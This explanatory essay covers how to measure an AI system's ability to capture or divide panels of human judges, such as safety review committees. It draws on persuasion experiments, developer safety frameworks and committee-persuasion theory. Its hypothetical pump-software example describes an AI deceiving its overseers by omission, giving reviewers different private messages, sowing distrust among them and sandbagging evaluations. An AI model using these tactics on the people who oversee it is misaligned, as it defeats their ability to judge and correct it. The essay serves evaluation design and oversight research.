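# Measuring an AI system's ability to divide or capture a group of human judges

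## What is being measured, and how does a panel differ from one person?

People who oversee AI systems often judge in groups. For example, a committee reads test results and decides whether a company may release a model, or a hospital board decides whether to use software that a model wrote. If the AI system can communicate with these judges, it might persuade the group of a conclusion that the evidence does not support. It might also set the members against each other so that they cannot judge well. No published study appears to have measured this whole ability on human overseers, so most of the evidence comes from related work such as persuasion experiments and role-play games.

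In a hypothetical case, five reviewers must decide whether control software that an AI system wrote for hospital drug pumps is safe to use. In 400 test runs, the pump gave 12 wrong doses, all to very light patients. The reviewers can read the test log, and they can question the AI system together or one at a time. They must return one answer.

The five form a panel, a small group of human judges who must reach one decision, by vote or by agreement. A steering AI is an AI system that has a goal for what the panel should do, whether its own or one given by experimenters. The target position is the decision it tries to obtain, here approval.

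Real bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resemble this panel. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, this group of company leaders reads reports on what a new model can do and on the safeguards around it. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation or find the safeguards insufficient, and OpenAI's leadership then decides. If a model drafted or summarised such a report, its text would reach the group's members without the model talking to any of them.

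### Capture and division

Capture means that the panel adopts the target position because of the AI's influence, when the same evidence, honestly presented, would not have led it there. Approval alone is therefore weak evidence of capture, because the pump software might be good enough and the five reviewers might have approved it after reading the log without the AI. To find out, experimenters need an honest-adviser arm, a comparison condition in which the same AI gives other panels the same evidence without trying to steer them. Assigning the target position at random also helps. If the AI argues for approval to half the panels and for rejection to the rest, experimenters can separate its influence from the reviewers' general caution.

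Division means that the AI's influence leaves panel members less able to agree, share information or trust one another than the evidence warrants. Disagreement alone does not count, because two reviewers can read the same log correctly and still reach different conclusions. Twelve errors in 400 runs might seem tolerable to a reviewer who plans to keep the pump out of children's wards, and intolerable to one who doubts that wards would follow such a rule.

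An AI can capture a panel without causing disagreement among its members. Suppose it gives all five reviewers a summary that truthfully reports that 97 percent of runs went well but omits that every failure involved a light patient. The reviewers trust the summary, discuss it amicably and approve the software unanimously, and they still trust each other as much as before.

An AI can also divide a panel and still fail to get the decision it was aiming for. After private conversations with the AI, two reviewers no longer believe what the other three tell them, and the panel stops pooling its findings. The panel still rejects the software, because the dosing errors are obvious enough for each reviewer to see alone. A test that scored only the final decision would record no harm, although the same panel might well fail on a harder case.

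Deadlock is hard to classify because it can produce the outcome the AI is arguing for without the panel adopting any position. This happens if the pumps already run the software and will keep running it until the panel decides otherwise. Whether it counts as capture depends on how the experimenters defined the target position, so they need to decide beforehand how to treat a deadlock.

### Good reasons, manipulation, and the difference between can and does

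A useful adviser sometimes changes people's minds. If the AI shows from the logs that a faulty simulator caused all 12 errors, the reviewers ought to move towards approval. Persuasion of this kind gives listeners relevant reasons that they can check. Manipulation bypasses their judgment, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting a known bias.

Recital 29 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, identifies manipulation by technique. It describes techniques that subvert or impair a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choice, whether the person is unaware of them or is aware but unable to resist. By that standard, warning the five reviewers that the AI has a goal does not make its methods fair. The recital, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers AI systems whose objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour, so a hidden intention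 is not essential.

Others judge influence mainly by its result. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines persuasion and manipulation together as causing significant shifts in human or model opinions through dialogue, especially by non-transparent or unfair influence. It treats a significant shift as the sign of success. This makes scoring easy, but an AI that convinced the reviewers with sound simulator logs would get the same score as one that convinced them with invented logs.

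The definition of capture is also based on results, but it subtracts what honest presentation would have achieved. Even so, capture and manipulation are not the same. An AI could deceive the panel into a decision that happens to be right, which would wrong the reviewers but would not count as capture. It could also argue openly for one side, using only true and relevant points, before a panel that hears nobody argue for the other. Many people would hesitate to call that manipulation, but it can lead the panel to a decision it would not have reached after a balanced account. A thorough test therefore needs to examine both the decisions and the transcripts.

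A test can measure an AI's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, or its propensity, which is how often it tries unprompted. An experimenter who instructs the AI to obtain approval measures capability. To measure propensity, the experimenter has to leave that instruction out and see whether the AI tries to steer the judges anyway, perhaps because their approval would let it finish some other task. A model with high propensity but little capability would make clumsy attempts that reviewers notice, while a capable model that rarely tries may look harmless until a user or later training gives it a reason to try.

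Google DeepMind (2026) measured both, calling them efficacy and propensity. It recorded each participant's starting attitude, then randomly assigned participants to a baseline without AI, to non-explicit steering or to explicit steering. Afterwards it measured attitudes again, tested behaviour, and surveyed and debriefed the participants. Measuring behaviour matters for panels too, since a reviewer may report doubts and still vote yes.

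A low capability score may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may reveal more. It also lists "sandbagging", a model's ability and propensity to respond differently in an evaluation than it would in real conditions. A model that sandbagged a persuasion test would appear less persuasive than it is.

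### What a group adds

In one-to-one persuasion, an AI or a person tries to change one listener's mind. A panel of five reviewers has five listeners, and also ten pairs of people who can influence each other. The consequences below follow from this structure, but how large each one is in practice has to be measured.

A reviewer whom the AI has convinced may repeat its argument in the meeting. The others then hear it from a colleague whose competence they respect, and they may not know it came from the AI. The AI can thus influence people it never persuaded directly. Discussion can also work against the AI, because one reviewer who finds a flaw in its argument can point it out to everyone. Two AI systems with the same success rate on single listeners could therefore perform very differently before panels, if one relies on arguments that remain convincing when repeated and scrutinized and the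 other on a rapport that ends with the conversation.

Private conversations also let the AI tell different members different things. Some tailoring is innocent, because a nurse and a statistician need different explanations of the same dosing error. It becomes suspect when the versions cannot all be true, or when the AI withholds a fact from the one person who would have seen its importance. If one reviewer has the list of patient weights and another has the list of failed runs, neither can see the dangerous pattern alone. An AI could accurately describe to each reviewer the list they already have, discourage wider discussion, and so hide the danger without saying anything false.

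Unlike a lone listener, members of a panel can defend against capture by comparing notes. If the AI told one reviewer that the errors were random and another that a software update had removed them, a short conversation between the two would expose the contradiction. This defence works only if members talk to each other and believe what they hear. Division is therefore harmful as well as unpleasant, because a panel whose members distrust each other has lost its best means of detecting an attempt at capture.

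The communication channels in an experiment therefore determine what it can detect. If the AI can speak only to the whole panel at once, the experiment cannot show whether the AI would exploit private channels. If each reviewer chats with the AI alone and then votes without discussion, the experiment is equivalent to five one-to-one tests with the answers added up.

Suppose that four of the five reviewers lean towards approval and the fifth has noticed the pattern in the patients' weights. The other four may treat her objection as stubbornness, and the AI may encourage them to. Faced with so much agreement, she may doubt her own reading of the log or keep it to herself. She may also speak up and prevent a wrong approval, since the others need only look at the log again to see that she is right. How many of them she must convince depends on the decision rule, which turns individual judgments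 into the panel's decision; under unanimity she can block approval by herself. The panel's average opinion before the meeting is the same whether or not she goes on to persuade the others, so experimenters could not use it to distinguish these outcomes until it was too late. They need to record who knew what, who spoke and how the others responded.

### What developers and regulators test today

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The latest wording found is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if its interactions could consistently and substantially shift beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings identified beforehand, and if additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably follow. The definition doesn't specify whether the target is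 one person or a group, and a safety committee could presumably count as a high-stakes context. Google calls the threshold exploratory. However, the human experiment that Google DeepMind described in 2026 used the individual participant as its unit and measured an attitude before and after.

Google also classes harmful manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. An AI that steers its own overseers fits better under misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google's misalignment risks include a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms. Google does not mention persuading a group of overseers there, so neither category clearly covers this ability.

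Providers who follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The other three risks they must always assess are loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes discussions about how providers should build realistic test scenarios for chatbots, third-party applications and AI agents. These settings specify where the AI operates but not how many people it faces, so providers appear to be free to choose whether to test on one person or a group.

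Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop specifically evaluating persuasive capabilities before release, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI said that its framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion risks do not meet the criteria. It handles persuasion risks through usage policies, investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave.

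One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision to downgrade deception was a mistake as language models grew more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher replied, in effect, that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment and that terms of service could deal with it. The researcher's point is strong for influence campaigns, whose effects spread through a population over months, but weaker for panels, because an experiment can have five reviewers judge a fixed body of evidence and reach a decision the same afternoon.

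OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The definition centres on influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets graded capability tiers for the other three risks but not for this one. It holds that monitoring after deployment may suit this risk better than evaluating models beforehand. The framework specifies no manipulation test on one person or on a group. It focuses on the public at large, which, unlike a panel, has no joint decision to make.

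These documents are still changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes an October revision of the Model Spec that makes human agency one of five core values and says models should help users reach their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the revision. Such a rule addresses a model's propensity to steer people, which is separate from how well it could steer a panel if it tried.

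The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to testing a decision. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which models held conversations of several turns with human participants on nine controversial topics, which again measured individual opinions. Their new tests replace the people with language models. In an "attitude reversal" test, ten models available by January 2026 tried to move a voter played by a fixed language model, and between 82.2 and 98.8 percent of attempts succeeded. Any movement in the intended direction counted as success, which is a low bar. In a "voting manipulation" test, success rates ranged from 65.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 94.4 percent for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1-8. The published voting results give one success rate for each persuading model and no measure of voters influencing each other, so they are not evidence about a deliberating group.

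A panel experiment that recorded opinions but not the decision could rank AI systems quite wrongly. Of the ten models, Doubao had the lowest success rate at shifting attitudes and the highest at obtaining votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared first place on attitudes, at 98.8 percent, and came seventh on votes, at 77.4 percent. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two rates, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order in both tests. However, ten models is a small sample, and the tests may differ in other ways.

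The result also depends on the listener. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7b, to resist persuasion, the average shift that eight persuading models produced in it fell from 3.56 to 1.34 points. A success rate against a model voter therefore applies only to that pair of persuader and listener, and finding out how well the same persuaders do against human reviewers would require testing them on human reviewers.

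## How does the panel's voting rule change what the AI must achieve?

A panel's decision rule sets how many reviewers an AI has to convince, so an AI with the same skill at convincing individuals can be almost certain to fail under one rule and likely to succeed under another. Even a success rate measured on human reviewers would therefore not show how often the AI gets the decision it wants from a panel.

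Suppose an AI has a 0.3 probability of winning over each judge on a panel of five, and that the judges are independent, so winning over one doesn't change its chances with the others. The probability that exactly k judges side with the AI is then C(5,k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(5−k), where C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of five. Summing this for three, four and five judges gives 16.3 percent, so the AI wins a majority in about one panel in six. It wins all five judges in 0.24 percent of panels, or about one in 400.

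The AI is much more likely to succeed if it only has to stop the panel from reaching a unanimous decision. It then needs just one holdout, and it fails to get one only when all five judges resist, which happens with probability 0.7^5, or 16.8 percent. In the other 83.2 percent of panels, it persuades at least one judge.

These percentages do not yet measure capture, because some judges would have sided with the AI after an honest presentation too. If each of the five judges would have objected with probability 0.1 anyway, 41 percent of panels would contain a holdout without any steering, and the AI's influence would account for the remaining 42 percentage points.

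### When judges err together

Judges on the same panel are rarely independent. The intraclass correlation measures how similar outcomes are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The beta-binomial model is a simple way to include this correlation in the calculation. It makes some panels easier to persuade than others by drawing a separate probability for each panel from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.3. Each of the panel's five judges is then independently won over with that probability.

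If the intraclass correlation is 0.2 (beta parameters 1.2 and 2.8), winning one judge raises the AI's chance of winning any other judge on that panel from 30 to 44 percent, and failing with one lowers it to 24 percent. The 0.2 is illustrative, and a real panel's correlation could be higher or lower.

| Judges the AI needs | Independent judges | Intraclass correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One, to block a unanimous decision | 83.2% | 70.0% |
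| Three, for a majority | 16.3% | 23.5% |
| Four | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| All five, for a unanimous decision | 0.24% | 2.7% |

The AI persuades an average of 1.5 judges per panel in both columns. Correlation produces more panels where several judges support the AI and also more where none do. This helps an AI that needs many votes and hurts one that needs only a single holdout. At a correlation of 1, the five judges would always vote the same way, and every row of the table would be 30 percent.

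Under majority rule, correlation between judges can also hurt the AI. If the AI won each judge with probability 0.7, the same correlation would lower its chance of winning a majority from 83.7 to 76.5 percent, because the judges would resist together more often. Its chance of winning all five would still rise, from 16.8 to 30.0 percent.

Judges' votes could be correlated for several reasons. If all five read the same AI-written summary, one misleading sentence can mislead them all. Discussion spreads both arguments and corrections, so it can change the average success rate as well as the correlation. Judges with the same training may also overlook the same problems. For example, five software engineers might all miss what a dosing error does to a small child. When votes are correlated, each extra judge on a panel adds less information, so an experiment needs more panels.

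Correlated error weakens a common argument for using panels. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its error rate falls towards zero as the panel grows. Suppose the AI argues for the wrong answer and again wins each judge with probability 0.3. A single judge errs 30 percent of the time, a majority of five independent judges errs 16.3 percent of the time, and a majority of fifteen errs 5.0 percent of the time. With the correlation of 0.2, a majority of five errs 23.5 percent of the time, and adding more judges never brings the rate below about 18 percent. If the AI wins each independent judge more than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to make the wrong decision.

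### What happens if the panel cannot agree

A deadlock helps the AI only if the default outcome, meaning what happens when the panel reaches no decision, matches the AI's goal. If a hospital will install pump software only when all five reviewers approve, an AI trying to get it installed must persuade all five, while an AI trying to keep it out needs to persuade only one. If the pumps already run the software and removing it takes all five votes, an AI trying to keep it in use needs to persuade only one reviewer.

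A test's description therefore has to state what happens by default when the panel deadlocks. The judges should know this too, because a judge who thinks deadlock is harmless may hold out more readily. Some organisations pass a deadlocked question to a senior manager or a new panel, so a holdout there delays the decision and may give the AI a different audience.

### What economists have proved about persuading committees

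Economists have modeled this problem mathematically, with a "sender" who wants a committee to approve a proposal whatever the facts are. In most of their models, the sender cannot lie. It chooses what evidence to produce, for example by designing a test, and must report the result. The committee members know how the test works and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Even so, choosing the test gives the sender considerable power.

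To see how the voting rule limits that power, suppose that 20 of every 100 control programs offered to the hospital are safe. Each of the five reviewers needs a different level of confidence that a program is safe before approving it, and their minimums are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 percent. An honest adviser would propose a test that only safe programs pass, and the panel would approve 20 in 100. A steering AI could propose a laxer test that every safe program and a quarter of the unsafe ones pass. Then 40 programs would pass, half of them unsafe, so a pass would make the reviewers 50 percent sure that a program is safe. That is enough for three of them, so under majority rule the panel would approve all 40.

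Under unanimity, the AI has to satisfy the reviewer who wants to be 80 percent sure that an approved program is safe. It can therefore let through at most one in sixteen unsafe programs, so that 25 of every 100 programs pass and 20 of those are safe. Compared with the honest test, the AI gains 20 bad approvals per 100 programs under majority rule and five under unanimity.

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) proves a general version of this result for public tests. A stricter rule forces the sender to supply better information. If members would all agree once they knew the facts, and they rank the possible facts in the same order from worst to best, every member does at least as well under unanimity as under any laxer rule. Without those conditions, a strict rule may block proposals that most members would rightly want.

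Majority rule is especially weak when members' interests differ. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters and three equally likely states of the world. Each state makes the proposal worth +1.1 to one voter and −1 to the other two. With no information all three voters expect to lose and reject the proposal, and with full information the two losers outvote the winner. The sender instead runs a test that reveals only one of the two losers. The other two voters then each see an even chance of winning 1.1 or losing 1, which is slightly favourable, so they vote yes. The proposal passes every time, although all three voters would have been better off on average without the test. Under unanimity it would never pass, because the three expected payoffs always add to −0.9 and so cannot all be positive.

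This argument for unanimity assumes that the sender wants to overturn the default. But if an AI prefers the default, a unanimity requirement means it needs only one judge to hold out. A stricter rule therefore cannot protect an organisation against both kinds of AI.

### Persuading key members first

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies a sponsor who chooses which committee members receive a detailed report, knowing that each must spend time to understand it. The sponsor looks for a member whose approval will convince the others, an effect the paper calls a persuasion cascade.

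Suppose two reviewers must both approve the pump software, one for adult wards and one for children's wards. Any software good enough for children is good enough for adults. Each reviewer must be at least 50 percent sure that the software suits their patients. Before reading the report, the adult-ward reviewer puts that chance at 45 percent and her colleague puts it at 30 percent. If the sponsor gives the report only to the adult-ward reviewer and she approves, her colleague can infer that the chance for his patients has risen to 30/45, or 67 percent, so he approves without reading it. The sponsor wins approval 45 percent of the time, instead of the 30 percent it would get if he read the report himself. In a third of the approvals won this way, the software is unsuitable for children.

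The key member must be open to persuasion but still credible. In the working-paper version of *Consensus building* (2007), a member so enthusiastic that she would approve without reading is no use to the sponsor, because her colleagues learn nothing from her endorsement. The sponsor benefits when members' interests are closely aligned, because one member's approval is then better evidence of what the others stand to gain. This correlation between interests can in turn produce a correlation between votes.

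Adding a member with a veto can even help the sponsor. Suppose half of all potential judges would read the report. The other half would refuse to read it and would reject the proposal if they sat alone, but would follow a colleague who had read it and approved. A randomly chosen judge reads the report half the time, while a random pair includes at least one reader three quarters of the time. The pair therefore approves more often than the single judge, although either member can veto.

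*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) finds the opposite, that under unanimity an extra member never helps the sender. The results differ because reading takes effort in Caillaud and Tirole's model but not in Bardhi and Guo's. Caillaud and Tirole's assumption seems more realistic for a panel that faces thousands of pages of test logs, so an organisation should be wary of treating each signature as a separate check.

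### Public and private messages

Every panel member sees a public message, but only one sees a private message. Bardhi and Guo show that under unanimity this difference does not matter to their ideal voters. A member's yes vote changes the outcome only if everyone else also votes yes, so each member decides as if all the others had received messages that favour approval.

Under majority rule, the difference between public and private messages can be very large. With public messages in the earlier example, the AI had to make the third reviewer 50 percent sure, so it gave the two least demanding reviewers more reassurance than they needed. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, explain how private, correlated messages let a sender use that extra reassurance to win over more demanding members. The messages create several possible majorities, and a member who receives a favourable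 message cannot tell which majority she belongs to.

Bardhi and Guo go further and prove that if the rule tolerates even one dissenter, private messages that draw on every member's interests can bring approval arbitrarily close to certain. The proof depends on when a single vote decides the outcome. On a five-member panel under majority rule, the sender almost always recommends approval to four or five members, so no single vote changes the outcome. In rare cases it recommends approval to exactly three, and it does this mainly when the proposal is good. A member who reasons that her vote matters only in those cases will follow the recommendation, and the panel will approve good and bad proposals alike. In the pump example, approvals would rise from 40 per 100 programs to nearly 100, compared with 25 under unanimity.

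Restricting evidence can prevent this. Bardhi and Guo find that approval is no longer certain, and every member is better off, if members have different interests and each may receive evidence only about her own. It also helps if members lose something personally by voting yes, as a reviewer might if she had to answer for a later accident. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies majority votes of this kind. Private messages still make adoption more likely than public ones do, but the sender cannot guarantee it if no member, deciding alone, would vote yes without persuasion. When the proposal is a mistake, members who lose less by voting yes are more likely to vote for it.

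### Where real panels depart from the theory

These results are all theorems about ideal voters, but real panels talk before they vote. Alonso and Câmara leave this discussion to later research. Bardhi and Guo consider adding a round of open discussion and find more than one possible outcome. Members might say nothing informative and vote as the sender intended. If they would all agree after pooling what they knew, they might instead share their messages truthfully, which could leave the sender worse off. The mathematics does not determine which of these a real panel would do.

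Some strategies can fail if panel members talk to each other before voting. Caillaud and Tirole show that a sponsor may gain by keeping members unsure whether a colleague has read the report, since each may then approve believing that someone else has checked. This strategy fails if members ask each other. Their simpler cascade, in which one member reads the report and the other follows, can still work if members talk, though they call that result fragile.

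Real judges also reason less strictly than the theory requires. Few reviewers are likely to ask what it would mean if their own vote were decisive, and the proof of near-certain approval depends on that step. Some reviewers may ignore an adviser they know recommends almost everything, and others may take a private recommendation at face value. In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, private messages benefit a sender when members vote sincerely, each acting on her own message, but sincere voting is not in any member's interest under the sender's best strategy.

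The theory may also understate what an AI could do. In most of these models, the sender reports test results truthfully and the panel members know how it chose the evidence. A steering AI could misreport a log or hide how it selected its examples, and busy reviewers might not notice. Experimenters could test whether unanimity still protects a panel from such an AI by randomly assigning panels to majority rule or unanimity and giving every panel the same AI and evidence.

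## How can one tell that a panel has been captured?

Whatever the voting rule, how often panels agree with an AI is a poor measure of its influence on them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions, which some of them answered while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the experimenters randomly told the model to argue for the correct answer or for the wrong one. Quiz takers agreed with it 88.6 percent of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 45.7 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Despite this gap in agreement, the two kinds of argument had effects of similar size. People who took the quiz alone already got most questions right, and compared with them, Claude's truthful arguments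 raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points while its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1.

### Excess capture

Excess capture is the rate at which panels reach the target decision when an AI steers them toward it, minus the rate at which they reach it with an honest adviser. Suppose 120 five-person panels evaluate the hospital pump software. Experimenters randomly give 60 of them an AI that steers toward approval and the other 60 an honest adviser. If 18 steered panels and 6 honestly advised panels approve the software, the rates are 30 and 10 percent, so excess capture is 20 percentage points.

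The standard error of this difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/60 + 0.1 × 0.9/60), or about 7 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 6 to 34 points. The experiment would give good evidence that the AI captures some panels, but the share could plausibly range from about one in sixteen to one in three. Although 600 people would take part, each panel counts only once because its five members produce a single decision.

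The figure describes the whole set of panels, so it can't be used to classify any one of them. About six of the 18 approvals would probably have happened anyway, but there is no way to tell from the count which six. The figure is also a net one. If the AI's pushing irritated two panels into rejecting software they would otherwise have approved, it must have won over 14 others for the net gain to be 12.

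Suppose another 60 panels face an AI whose target is rejection, and 57 of them (95 percent) reject the software. The honestly advised panels rejected it 90 percent of the time, so excess capture in this direction is only 5 points, and it could not have exceeded 10. The approval rate is 30 percent when the AI's target is approval and 5 percent when it is rejection. Experimenters could detect this 25-point gap just by randomly assigning the target, but they would need the honest-adviser arm to tell that 20 of the points come from pushing panels towards approval. They should also report the two directions separately, because averaging them would hide this difference.

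Published experiments on individuals show that the measured effect depends heavily on the comparison. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical choices with help from a neutral AI, an AI with a hidden goal, or an AI with a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics. The neutral AI was close to an honest-adviser arm. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the hidden-goal AI and 12.8 percent with the neutral one. This 29.5-point difference is the counterpart, for individuals, of excess capture in a panel. Adding the psychological tactics made almost no difference. The effect on financial choices is less certain, because the paper's abstract implies a gap of 26.5 points and its results section a gap of 33.1.

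The Google DeepMind experiment that measured efficacy and propensity separately used a different control. It had 10,101 participants, and those in the control condition read information cards that also favoured one side (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). It therefore measured how much more a one-sided conversation influences people than one-sided reading does. On health questions, an AI with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. The AI may have been weak or the cards strong, and only a balanced control could distinguish between these explanations.

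### Accuracy loss and average shift

If the experimenters know the right answer, perhaps because they planted a fault in the software, they can also measure accuracy loss, which is the share of correct decisions with an honest adviser minus the share with a steering AI. The quiz gives a rough idea of its size for individuals. People were right 70.2 percent of the time alone, 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Deception therefore lowered accuracy by 15.1 points compared with working alone and 27.3 points compared with truthful persuasion. The loss compared with an honest adviser probably lies between these figures, because such an adviser would work from the evidence and sometimes be wrong, while the truthful Claude knew which answer to defend.

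A study has to report accuracy separately for right and wrong targets. Accuracy averaged 68.8 percent across Claude's two conditions, close to the 70.2 percent that people achieved alone, so a pooled score would have made an influential model appear to have almost no effect.

Accuracy loss equals excess capture on a yes-or-no question if the AI always argues for the wrong answer and every panel reaches a decision. With more options, the two can differ. An AI arguing for approval of the pump software might confuse a panel into ordering a pointless repair, which is a wrong decision but not the one the AI argued for.

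Some decisions are matters of degree, such as how to divide money among charities or the lowest patient weight at which a pump may be used. For these, experimenters can report the average shift, which is how much closer steered panels come to the target, on average, than honestly advised panels do. If honestly advised panels set the minimum weight at 40 kilograms on average and steered panels set it at 31, the average shift is 9 kilograms. Every panel may have moved by 9 kilograms, or a third of them may have moved by 27 while the rest ignored the AI. If patients under 35 kilograms are the ones at risk, the share of panels that set a limit below 35 matters more than the average.

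### Tracing the influence

These outcome measures show whether the AI changed decisions but not how, so experimenters can also examine the panel's stated reasons. They can list the claims that appear in the AI's messages but not in the test log. Coders who don't know which arm a panel was in can then look for those claims in its discussion and written decision. If a panel approves the pump software because "the errors were random", and that claim came only from the AI, the AI's influence is fairly clear.

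This method works less well when the log supports the same argument, because the reviewers could have found it themselves. People may also pick a convenient reason after they have decided. An AI that misleads by omission makes no false claim to trace, so coders should also check which important facts, such as the patients' weights, never came up.

Counting manipulative techniques in the transcript is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check the AI's messages on public policy for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of messages when the AI's instructions were to manipulate people, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a covert goal. Yet the instructions to manipulate did not make the AI significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour on policy questions.

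Experimenters can also ask panel members whether they noticed the AI steering them. Most people in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues found the manipulative AIs helpful. In the emotional dilemmas, 8.1 percent of those who had the hidden-goal AI mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 2.5 percent of those who had the neutral AI, a difference that could easily be chance. For financial choices, the figures were 13.2 percent and zero. Nobody asked the participants directly, so more may have been suspicious. A panel test should ask directly, and it should also ask panels that received honest advice, because their answers show how often people suspect an adviser who has done nothing wrong.

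People who notice an AI arguing against a correct answer can become less open to its influence later. In an exploratory analysis of the quiz, Liu, Salvi and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it. Their agreement with Claude then dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. A panel that works with the same AI for months would have many chances to notice this, while one that meets it for a single afternoon may have none, so their rates of capture could differ considerably.

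### Compliance and changed belief

A panel member can go along with her colleagues and vote for a decision that she privately thinks is wrong, which psychologists call compliance. If the AI persuades three of the five reviewers and the other two give in to their colleagues, the vote is unanimous although the AI changed only three minds. The panel was still captured if it would have decided otherwise with an honest adviser.

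Compliance is common in real groups even when no AI is involved. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in serious criminal trials at four American courts. One question asked what verdict each juror would have given as a one-person jury. According to the article's tables, 351 jurors, or one in ten, would have decided differently from their jury. Of these, 82 held out until the jury failed to reach a verdict, and 269 went along with the others. Depending on how one defines the jury's verdict, between 38 and 54 percent of juries had at least one member who privately disagreed. (The abstract says that over a third of jurors disagreed, but the tables support such a figure only for juries.)

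Not all 269 were silently defiant. They had been less certain of their first vote than other jurors, and over 40 percent said they changed their minds during deliberation. Waters and Hans also point out that some may have taken the question to mean their opinion before the discussion began. A panel experiment can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a private judgment both before and after the meeting.

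A later private vote shows how much of the AI's effect outlasts the pressure of the meeting. In the pump example, suppose the reviewers all vote again by secret ballot a week later, before anyone tells them about the experiment. A majority now favours approval in 12 of the 60 steered panels and 5 of the 60 honestly advised ones, so excess capture has fallen from 20 points to about 12. The 8-point drop might reflect compliance, although some reviewers may have reconsidered or forgotten the AI's arguments.

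A comparison of how many panels held to their decision should count all 60 panels in each arm, not just those that approved, 18 in one arm and 6 in the other. The panels that approved are no longer random samples. The six that approved after honest advice were probably unusually keen on the software to begin with, and might stick to their view for that reason.

The experimenters could run a harder test by giving every panel new evidence, in this case a plain table showing that all 12 dosing errors involved very light patients. Reviewers who had merely complied may welcome a reason to reverse the decision, while those whose beliefs the AI changed may explain the table away. If steered panels still approve much more often than honestly advised ones after seeing the table, the AI has affected how they read evidence, which is worse for an oversight body than one bad vote.

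### Questions with no correct answer

Two reviewers who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many dosing errors a hospital should tolerate in exchange for faster treatment. Accuracy loss has no meaning for such a question, but excess capture can still be measured because it needs only a comparison arm. People can dispute what honest advice in that arm would be, though, because an adviser who opens with the patients harmed and one who opens with the patients helped may both be truthful yet lead panels to different decisions.

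*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes the deliberative poll as a standard that no AI wrote. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. The benchmark takes 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. The proposals cover subjects from taxes and voting rules to how chatbots should behave. The benchmark tests whether talking to an AI moves opinion in the same direction as the polls did.

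The *DeliberationBench* experiment randomly assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. According to the paper's supplement, the only instruction to the models in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. The experiment therefore measured the models' ordinary influence, not how much they could steer people if they tried.

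Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for the general policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), and it did not appear among people who had discussed travel. The six models had very similar effects. However, only the polls narrowed the spread of opinions. The standard deviation fell by 0.13 points in the polls, on a 0-to-10 scale, and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although that rise did not differ significantly from the control group's. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and stayed about the same after the conversations.

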